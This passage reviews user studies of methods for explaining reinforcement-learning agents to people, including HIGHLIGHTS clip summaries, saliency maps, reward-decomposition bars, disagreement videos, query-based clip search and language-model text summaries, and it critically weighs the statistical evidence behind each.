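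The maps had their best result here with random clips, raising accuracy from 54% to 65%, though this increase was also not statistically significant (p = 0.062, effect size 0.21). They added almost nothing with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.307). The maps may partly compensate for uninformative clips, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because viewers of the same random clips appeared to do worse with them in the object task.

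What "better" means is also less clear when agents have different goals. Huber and colleagues used the average game score. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a later study with similar Pacman agents, shows how much this choice can matter. Its fear-ghosts agent averaged 944 points and survived for 6,490 steps, while an agent that preferred blue ghosts averaged 2,036 points and survived for 708. A viewer who judged the agents by survival would correctly choose the fear-ghosts agent, even though it scored lower.

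When people described agents, those who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more satisfied than those who watched random clips, both without maps (p = 0.021) and with them (p = 0.035). When people chose between agents, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips improved accuracy but didn't significantly raise satisfaction. Maps made no significant difference to satisfaction in either task.

### Why the maps helped so little

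Most people seem to have ignored the overlay. Participants mentioned it in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy, and in even fewer of their reasons for choosing between agents. One participant wrote that the green area "needed to be bigger or more prominent". The overlay also changed as the video played, and each clip lasted less than three seconds unless the viewer paused it (21 states at four frames per state and 30 frames per second).

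In pilot tests, Huber and colleagues found that some viewers misread the maps. They took widely scattered attention as a good sign because the agent seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. People who knew about machine learning found the maps easier to interpret. In the main study, 17 participants with advanced AI experience completed the agent comparisons. Those with maps averaged 2.25 or 2.5 correct choices out of three, depending on their group, compared with 1.6 for those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips alone. But each group had only four or five of these participants.

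*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reported more success with similar overlays in an earlier experiment. The researchers trained one Breakout agent to rely on hint pixels added to the screen. After watching ordinary video, 67.7% of participants thought this agent mainly used the ball. After watching the same video with overlays, 67.7% said it used the hint pixels. The agent relied on an unusual source of information, and the overlays showed it directly. Huber and colleagues' agents had different goals but attended mostly to the same place, so their attention was a poor clue to their goals.

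Researchers can also read too much into these maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents and found that only three came with further experimental evidence. Most of the claims explained the highlighted areas after the fact, with a story about what the agent had learned. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps in this field as mainly exploratory. It proposes measuring how an agent's attention changes, which would help researchers diagnose problems but wouldn't make the overlays easier for the public to read.

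### Splitting an action's value into its rewards

The second study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars instead of maps. The bars come from *reward decomposition*, the method Anderson and colleagues used for the bars in their tank game.

For example, two cars might each earn one reward for speed and another for driving in the right-hand lane. Both are behind a slow vehicle and can either accelerate to pass it or immediately move right.

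| Car | Action | Expected from speed | Expected from right-hand lane | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerate | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| A | Move right | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | Accelerate | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| B | Move right | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Both cars accelerate because 7 is more than 6, so a clip of this moment would look the same for both. The moment is also equally important for both, so HIGHLIGHTS would not distinguish between them. The bars show that car A accelerates for the speed itself, while car B accelerates because passing should give it more time in the right-hand lane afterwards.

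The agent has to learn the separate numbers during training. One network produces a set of Q-values for each kind of reward, and the agent acts on their sum. The bars therefore show numbers the agent uses, whereas a saliency map is a reconstruction made after training. The bars show only what the agent expects to happen, which may be wrong.

### Highway and Pacman

Septon and colleagues used two environments. In Highway, a car drives among other vehicles on a road with several lanes. Four agents received different rewards for the same three behaviours, and each lost 3 points for a crash.

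| Highway agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

One Pacman agent preferred normal pills, one preferred power pills and one preferred blue ghosts. The researchers couldn't read these preferences directly from the rewards. The agent with unmodified rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many, even though each was worth only 1 point and a blue ghost was worth at least 20. So the researchers watched several full games and inspected the Q-values to decide what each agent preferred. The Pacman test is slightly circular as a result, because the bars show viewers some of the numbers the researchers used to set the correct answers.

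For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people remained in the Highway study and 159 in the Pacman study. Each person saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, which Septon and colleagues call *frequency sampling*. Participants saw eight moments per agent in Highway and five in Pacman.

Participants who weren't shown the bars saw these moments as short videos. Those who were shown the bars saw a still image of the central state, because the bars change from state to state and take time to read. No group saw images without bars or videos with bars, so the study can't separate the effect of the bars from whatever viewers lost by not seeing the agent move.

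In both environments, people with bars identified preferences significantly better than people with videos, whichever method had chosen the moments. The evidence was stronger in Pacman (p below 0.001 for every comparison) than in Highway (p between 0.014 and 0.018). Septon and colleagues gave no standardised effect sizes, so we can't tell from these p-values in which environment the bars helped more.

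When viewers saw no bars, HIGHLIGHTS videos did better than frequency-sampled videos in Pacman (p = 0.002), but the two did not differ significantly in Highway. Once bars were added, the choice of clips made no significant overall difference in either environment.

The bars did not make people feel better informed. In Highway, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in all four groups. In Pacman, average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 for the groups with HIGHLIGHTS, bars or both, and 4.93 for the group with neither. Judged by satisfaction alone, bars and HIGHLIGHTS videos would seem to work equally well in Pacman, but people with bars were considerably more accurate.

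### The averages hide differences between agents

Septon and colleagues reported separate results for two agents whose top preferences were close together. The Fast and Furious car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The Blue Ghost agent's Q-values for blue ghosts were only slightly higher than those for normal pills. The table shows how often viewers judged these preferences correctly.

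| What viewers saw | Fast and Furious | Blue Ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-sampled videos | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 30% |
| Frequency-sampled images with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS images with bars | 55% | 31% |

For Fast and Furious, adding bars raised accuracy by 26 percentage points with frequency-sampled moments and by 29 with HIGHLIGHTS. Using HIGHLIGHTS instead of frequency sampling added 8 points without bars and 11 with them. For the Blue Ghost agent, HIGHLIGHTS helped more than bars did. It added 18 points without bars and 11 with them, while bars added 8 points with frequency-sampled moments and 1 with HIGHLIGHTS. Two bars of nearly equal height may suggest that the agent is indifferent, while a video of Pacman chasing a ghost suggests a clear preference.

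Septon and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that combining the two methods helps when an agent's preferences are close. The combination did no better than HIGHLIGHTS videos alone for the Blue Ghost agent, and for Fast and Furious its confidence interval (41% to 69%) overlaps with that of frequency-sampled images with bars (34% to 54%). The researchers also picked these two agents out of seven as examples of a benefit. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time, so none of the presentations reliably conveyed the Blue Ghost agent's main preference.

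### When clips matter and when explanations matter

Both studies found that HIGHLIGHTS videos worked better than random ones in Pacman. A Pacman agent's goal shows mainly around particular events, which random clips can miss. One participant in Septon and colleagues' study inferred a preference from seeing that Pacman "would go for a power pill, eat it and turn around". In Highway, almost any stretch of driving shows which lane the car uses and how fast it goes. Septon and colleagues suggest that the range of possible behaviour there is too narrow for the choice of clips to matter.

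That explanation is plausible but untested. The Highway summaries also contained more clips, which gives random selection a better chance of including something useful. They used the original best-minus-worst formula, while the Pacman summaries used best minus second best.

The bars helped in both environments, though not for every agent, and the benefit depended on the question. Participants had to rank kinds of reward, and the bars were labelled with those same rewards. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars especially well. They didn't ask participants which agent would score more, and bars might help less with that, since an agent can expect large rewards and fail to get them.

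In the published version of the paper, Septon and colleagues conclude from the contrast with the saliency study that explanations should be part of the agent's own decision process and should be shown on still images. The bars differed from the maps in both respects, and participants also had a different task, so comparing the two studies can't establish which change made the difference. A group that saw saliency maps on still images would have helped to separate the effects of these changes.

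### Later attempts to add what the clips leave out

A clip shows what happened after the agent's choice but not what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) added this alternative to the clips in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. At each step of a Highway drive, their program saves the current state, forces the car to take its second-best action and lets it drive on for seven steps. Viewers see the real car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from it.

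The program can also use these alternatives to choose moments for a summary. It scores a moment by

$$I(s) = \left|V(s_{\text{chosen}}) - V(s_{\text{alternative}})\right|$$

where the two states are those the car reaches at the end of each path. If they are worth 20 and 12, the importance is 8. HIGHLIGHTS compares the estimated values of actions before the agent takes them, whereas this score uses the situations they lead to. Like HIGHLIGHTS, it still relies on the agent's own estimates.

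In two user studies, Amitai and colleagues asked people to rank the preferences of three driving agents. In both, people who saw reward bars and alternative paths together did better than people who saw either one alone. This supports combining explanations more strongly than Septon and colleagues' results did, perhaps because the bars give the agent's reasons while the paths show the consequences. But both studies used Highway, where the choice of clips had made little difference before, so they don't show whether the combination would work in a game like Pacman.

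In 2025, Admoni and colleagues tried replacing the clips with text. Their program converts 50 recorded runs into written descriptions of what the agent saw and did, then uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to summarise the patterns. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of three agents that had to unlock a door. One agent could see everything in front of it and succeeded in 93% of runs, one saw only a 3 × 3 area and succeeded in 77%, and one acted at random and never succeeded. Participants preferred the text and identified the agents at least as well with it as with the videos.

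The text could include facts that a handful of clips cannot show. For example, it described the first agent's runs as usually taking 15 to 25 steps, and the recorded average was 20.25. The experiment therefore compared a summary of 50 whole runs with a summary of a few moments, more than it compared text with video. The three agents also differed mainly in what they could see and whether they had a strategy, so the experiment is weaker evidence about agents that are equally competent but have different goals, like the Highway drivers.

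## Summaries made for a particular task or question

The designer of a general summary doesn't know what questions viewers will have. In the Frogger study, clips of moments when an agent was certain or uncertain gave a tolerable picture of where each agent spends its time, but a poor one of where two of the agents needed practice. A designer can instead start from one question and choose material that answers it. Researchers have tried this for people who want to choose between two agents, find a fault or identify an agent's goal.

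### Showing where two agents disagree

Summarising agents separately can make unequal agents look alike. HIGHLIGHTS picks the states where an agent's choice matters most, and many of these matter because of the game itself. On the last log before a lilypad, any competent Frogger agent has a large gap between its Q-values and hops north. Suppose one agent reaches that log on nine attempts out of ten and another on four out of ten. Both summaries could consist of five successful hops, so a viewer would think the agents equally good. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what each agent would have done in the other's situations.

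In *I Don't Think So*, Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir avoid both problems by putting two agents in the same situations. One agent, the *Leader*, plays the game. At each step, the program checks which action the second agent, the *Disagreer*, would take. When the two actions differ, the program saves the game and lets the Disagreer play on for five steps in Frogger or ten in a driving simulator. It then restores the saved game and the Leader continues. The agents swap roles after ten games because the Leader determines which situations come up. For example, if the Leader in Frogger always died on the road, the program would never find a disagreement about the river.

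Many disagreements make no difference. Two cars might pass a slow vehicle on opposite sides and end up in the same place. The program therefore ranks disagreements by where they lead:

$$I(s) = \left|V(s_L) - V(s_D)\right|, \qquad V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s)$$

Here $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the final states on the Leader's and the Disagreer's separate paths. $V_L$ and $V_D$ are the two agents' own estimates of how good a state is, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The summary shows the five highest-ranked disagreements, with both agents on the screen, and leaves out near-duplicates.

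| | Leader's end state, as rated by Leader and Disagreer | Disagreer's end state, as rated by Leader and Disagreer | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think the Leader did better | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Each prefers its own result | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0 |

As the second row shows, the formula ignores a disagreement if each agent strongly prefers its own result. It should therefore work better for agents that differ in skill than for agents that have different goals.

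The two user studies fit this pattern. In the first, 74 people compared three Frogger agents made with Sequeira and Gervasio's software. The best had trained for 2,000 games and averaged 110,000 points. Another, which could not see as far, averaged 55,000, and the third, with half the training, averaged 50,000. For each pair, one group watched a HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, and the other watched two disagreement videos, one with each agent as Leader.

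People who saw disagreements chose the better agent significantly more often than HIGHLIGHTS viewers in all three comparisons. The p-values were about 0.00002 for both pairs that included the best agent and 0.018 for the two weaker agents. The last result is less certain because the two weaker agents' average scores were close and each came from only ten games. HIGHLIGHTS viewers often rejected the best agent, apparently because one clip showed its frog jumping between logs as if undecided. HIGHLIGHTS had worked in a preliminary experiment with Frogger agents of very different skill, so the problem seems to arise when all the agents play reasonably well.

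The second study used the driving simulator and three cars with different rewards. One earned points for speed and a clear road ahead, one for keeping its distance from other cars, and one for speed and driving in the right-hand lane. Each of 45 people saw both kinds of summary and said which car showed a given trait more strongly. They did significantly better with Disagreements in one comparison (p = 0.014), mostly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeping car happened to show it in the right-hand lane, which made it look like the car rewarded for driving there. On another question, they did somewhat better with HIGHLIGHTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187).

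The method also needs Q-values from both agents and a simulator that can save and restore the game, and it compares only two agents at a time. It can't reveal a fault that both agents share. Two Frogger agents that never enter the river would not disagree about it, so a viewer might pick the better one without learning that neither can finish the game.

### Checking whether an update helped

The disagreement videos differed from the HIGHLIGHTS videos both in the moments they showed and in putting both agents on one screen. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) separated these effects in a study with 280 participants. Each participant watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid and corrected its moves. A program then offered to replace the agent with the pre-trained one that best matched the corrections, and the participant could accept or reject it. Each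 participant went through this process five times.

Three groups watched the old and new agents side by side before deciding whether to accept the update. One group saw them on the board where participants had made their corrections, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no comparison and had to accept every update.

People who saw the board with the largest difference picked the agent with the higher average score across 18 boards more often than people who saw a random board (p < 0.0001) or the original board (p = 0.003). All three groups had a side-by-side view, so the choice of situation itself matters. The benefit was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, people who saw the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board. Without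 a revealing example, people tended to assume that their corrections had helped.

The original board was better for the narrower question of which agent did better on that board. When an update improved the agent, people who saw the original board answered this correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the largest difference. So even for the same two agents, the best demonstration depended on whether people wanted to know about one situation or all of them. These differences did not show up in satisfaction ratings, which averaged 4.98, 4.61 and 4.90 out of 7 in the three groups and did not differ significantly.

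The method assumes that the program can score both agents by the rewards the person cares about, because it needs those scores to find the board with the largest difference. But a program with those scores could simply report which agent is better. The board with the largest difference may also be unrepresentative. If the new agent scores 6 points more on one board and 1 point less on each of the other 17, it is worse on average, but the demonstration would show the one board where it does better.

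### Separate summaries of a team

Separate summaries can also mislead people about agents that work together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams of robots in which each robot has its own policy and sees only nearby squares. The most obvious summary shows each robot's likeliest sequence of tasks, but these sequences may not belong together. For example, two robots might divide their work like this:

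| First robot | Second robot | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fights the fire | Fights the fire | 20% |
| Fights the fire | Rescues the victim | 40% |
| Rescues the victim | Fights the fire | 40% |

Two robots each fight the fire in 60% of runs, but both fight it in only 20%. In the other 80%, one of them rescues the victim. Separate summaries would show both robots at the fire, because each is there in most runs.

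Boggess and colleagues instead draw one diagram for the whole team. Each point is a task, labelled with the robots that complete it, and an arrow means that one task comes before another. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with summaries based on these diagrams and 3.1 with separate charts (p ≤ 0.01). Boggess and colleagues suggest that the separate charts misled people about joint behaviour, but they didn't test this directly. The charts were also more cluttered, with 534 points for a team of nine robots with seven tasks, compared with eight in the diagram.

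However, each diagram covers only one run, and that team produced a different diagram in each of 100 runs. Participants saw the three most frequent plans, so the summary left out what the team does rarely.

### Letting users ask for clips

All the methods described so far fix the question in advance. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) lets users choose it by describing the clips they want to see. An expert first defines features that a program can check in every frame, such as "lane 1" or "behind another car". The user then picks from menus how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between.

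The program translates these choices into *linear temporal logic*, a notation for how conditions develop over time. Suppose a user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point has no car in front of it. The formula is

$$(\text{lane 1} \land \text{behind}) \;\land\; F\,\neg\text{behind} \;\land\; F\,G\,\text{lane 4}$$

$F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from here to the end", so the last part requires the car to be in lane 4 when the clip finishes. The program reads through the recordings until it reaches the end of a stretch that fits the formula, then reads backwards to find its start. The search takes about a fifth of a second, and the whole process, including making the video, takes less than two seconds.

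The menus replaced free text, which was too vague in pilot studies. One person asked for clips in which "the Frog takes time before jumping on a log", but a program can't search for that unless someone specifies how long the Frog must wait. The driving menus allow 30,000 different queries.

In a first study, 38 people without specialist training learned to use the menus in about ten minutes. They then matched queries to videos and to written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. People found the system effective but were neutral about its efficiency, and several wanted fewer options.

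#### Finding a fault

The second study tested whether queries help people find out what is wrong with an agent. Amitai and colleagues built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. It then switched to a second policy and tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to identify what triggered the change.

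The students watched two examples of the fault, suggested possible triggers and then used a system to check them. Eight used ASQ-IT, which returned up to four clips at a time. The other five browsed 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in order of importance. An exact answer earned 3 points and a partly correct one earned 1. Before checking, students could also earn 2 points by listing the exact trigger among several guesses.

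| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among the first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Clips watched while checking, on average | 30 | 47 |

The final answers alone are weak evidence for ASQ-IT, because with so few students, a difference between four out of eight and one out of five could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.56). It is more interesting that four ASQ-IT users improved their scores and none did worse, while three HIGHLIGHTS users replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one. The scoring method exaggerates the drop, because students who had listed several guesses had to settle on one, but these three had the right answer and couldn't confirm it.

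To confirm a guess, students needed to see what the car did both with and without the suspected trigger. ASQ-IT users could request both kinds of clip. HIGHLIGHTS users could not choose which situations they saw, and they complained that the clips tended to show moments close to a crash but not always the trigger. This happens because HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips by importance, and a wrong action matters most just before a collision, while the cause of the fault may lie several seconds earlier.

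The test suited ASQ-IT especially well because the fault's trigger combined two features already in the menus, so a single query could isolate it. No query could have isolated a fault that depended on the car's speed or its distance from other cars, which participants in the first study had asked to be able to specify. A researcher also sat with each student throughout and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made them more thorough than they would be alone.

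The system's main drawback is that users must know what to ask and how to interpret the answer. One student added "lane 1" as the end of a query, hoping to see the car attempt the manoeuvre and perhaps fail. The researcher had to explain that the system returns only clips that match the query. Someone who asks for clips that start on Frogger's road and end across the river will likewise see only successful crossings, even if the frog dies on most attempts.

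Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then using queries to examine particular behaviour. That seems sensible, but the table doesn't show that HIGHLIGHTS is better for forming ideas. Everyone made their first guesses after watching the same two examples, so the HIGHLIGHTS group may just have guessed well.

### Replacing the clips with a written summary

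A query system is of little use to someone with no particular question. Admoni and colleagues compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with written summaries from their system, SySLLM, which needs no question from the user. SySLLM uses fixed rules to turn recorded runs into a written log, with entries such as the position of a key and "turn left". It then gives the log to a language model with instructions to describe the agent's habits, efficiency, field of vision and randomness.

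Language models can produce a different answer each time, so SySLLM generates ten summaries and selects one. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SySLLM then averages the lists and picks the summary that ranks fifth in closeness to the average. Admoni and colleagues found that the closest summaries tended to be too general, while the most distant ones focused on details of particular runs.

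#### Results for each agent

In the user study, 192 participants either read a SySLLM summary or watched a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of 20 highlights for each of the three door-unlocking agents. They then had to pick the same agent from three new videos of about 20 seconds each.

| Agent | Odds ratio for a correct choice | p-value for accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed (wide view) | 0.58 | 0.31 | No significant difference |
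| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 | No significant difference |
| Short-sighted (3 × 3 view) | 1.39 | 0.39 | Higher with text (p = 0.0008) |

Both formats beat guessing for all three agents, and the difference between the formats was not significant for any agent. If the ratios are text to video, text did slightly better for the short-sighted agent and slightly worse for the other two.

These results don't show that the formats are equally good. If 85% of people had recognised the goal-directed agent from the video, an odds ratio of 0.58 would mean that only about 77% recognised it from the text. A study of this size could easily miss such a difference. With the short-sighted agent, text made people more confident but not significantly more accurate, which is a familiar problem.

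In a separate task, people watched two minutes of complete runs and then rated the text and video summaries for the same agent. The text scored higher on every measure, and 75.5% said it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Some liked the text because it gave them an interpretation, whereas they had to work one out themselves from the video, but this is useful only if the interpretation is right.

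#### What the text missed or got wrong

A written claim is easy to check. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticises clip-based methods for being evaluated only through user studies, which it links to problems of scale and consistency.

 

Admoni and colleagues checked the text with six graduate students who research reinforcement learning. The students watched about two minutes of each agent and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's text covered 69% of the students' points about the goal-directed agent, with half credit for partial matches, and 88% of their points about the short-sighted agent. The students also confirmed 86% of the text's points about the goal-directed agent and 84% of those about the short-sighted one. Some of the unconfirmed points may have been true, since the text described 50 runs and the students had seen only a few.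 The check left out the random agent.

Other errors are clearer. The summary of an agent in a different maze included the statement that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which all three students who assessed it rejected. A sample summary of the goal-directed agent refers to 70 runs, although the log contained 50. The model may have taken the number from its instructions, which gave a limit of 70 steps per run.

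More seriously, the same sample wrongly suggests that the goal-directed agent has a limited range of vision and must move closer to distant objects to detect them. Its wide view was the main difference between it and the short-sighted agent. GPT-4 Turbo was already an old model in 2025, so newer models may make fewer such errors, but a reader who sees only the text cannot spot them.

A later version of the work, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to longer games by adding two agents that play Crafter, a survival and toolmaking game inspired by Minecraft. The logs can be too long for the language model, so the program summarises them in parts and then summarises the summaries. The paper reports the same number of participants and the same 75.5% preference for text as the earlier version, so it seems to add no new evidence from viewers.

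*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar process for agents that negotiate with one another. It condenses game records of about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 10,000, combines them in batches, and uses a language model to suggest how the agents' behaviour changed during training. It treats these suggestions as hypotheses, which is safer because the text may contain errors.

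Simpler programs can avoid invented claims but still miss behaviour. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) includes an algorithm that groups similar states, keeps the most common ones in each group and reports only the features they all share. Keeping only the most common states could leave out a rare but disastrous situation.

### Identifying what an agent was trained to do

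The goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues is based on a question a developer might ask about a misbehaving agent: what is it trying to achieve? The study used four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarded respectively for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. Each of the 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Each explanation covered a single decision, so the study didn't test summaries made of several clips.

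| What people saw | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

Guessing would give 25%. "Confidence" here means that people called themselves confident or very confident.

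The two explanations that covered future behaviour did best, which makes sense because a goal takes many steps to achieve. A single move to the left could serve any of the four goals. People shown the next action still felt confident in more than half of their answers, but only 21% of their very confident answers were right. They rated their understanding of the next-action explanation at 3.50 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.56 for the video.

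Accuracy also varied with the agent's goal. People correctly identified the agent that hunted pills and ghosts most often (69.3%) and the one that ate dots least often (40.5%). They mistook the dot-eating agent for the hunting one slightly more often than they identified it correctly. An agent chasing pills also eats the dots in its path, so short videos of the two may look much the same. For the agent that tried to lose a life, 45 answers were correct, but 28 were "pills and ghosts" and 21 were "survival".

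The forecasts worked well only for that last agent (50.5%) and were close to guessing for the others. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. Descriptions of the next action worked best for the agent whose goal was to survive (46.5%), but people chose survival most often whatever the agent's goal. They may have assumed that the agent was playing as a person would. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

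The study gave people a list of four goals, one of which was always correct. A developer whose agent has learned something unintended has no such list, and the agent's actual goal may be one that nobody has considered.
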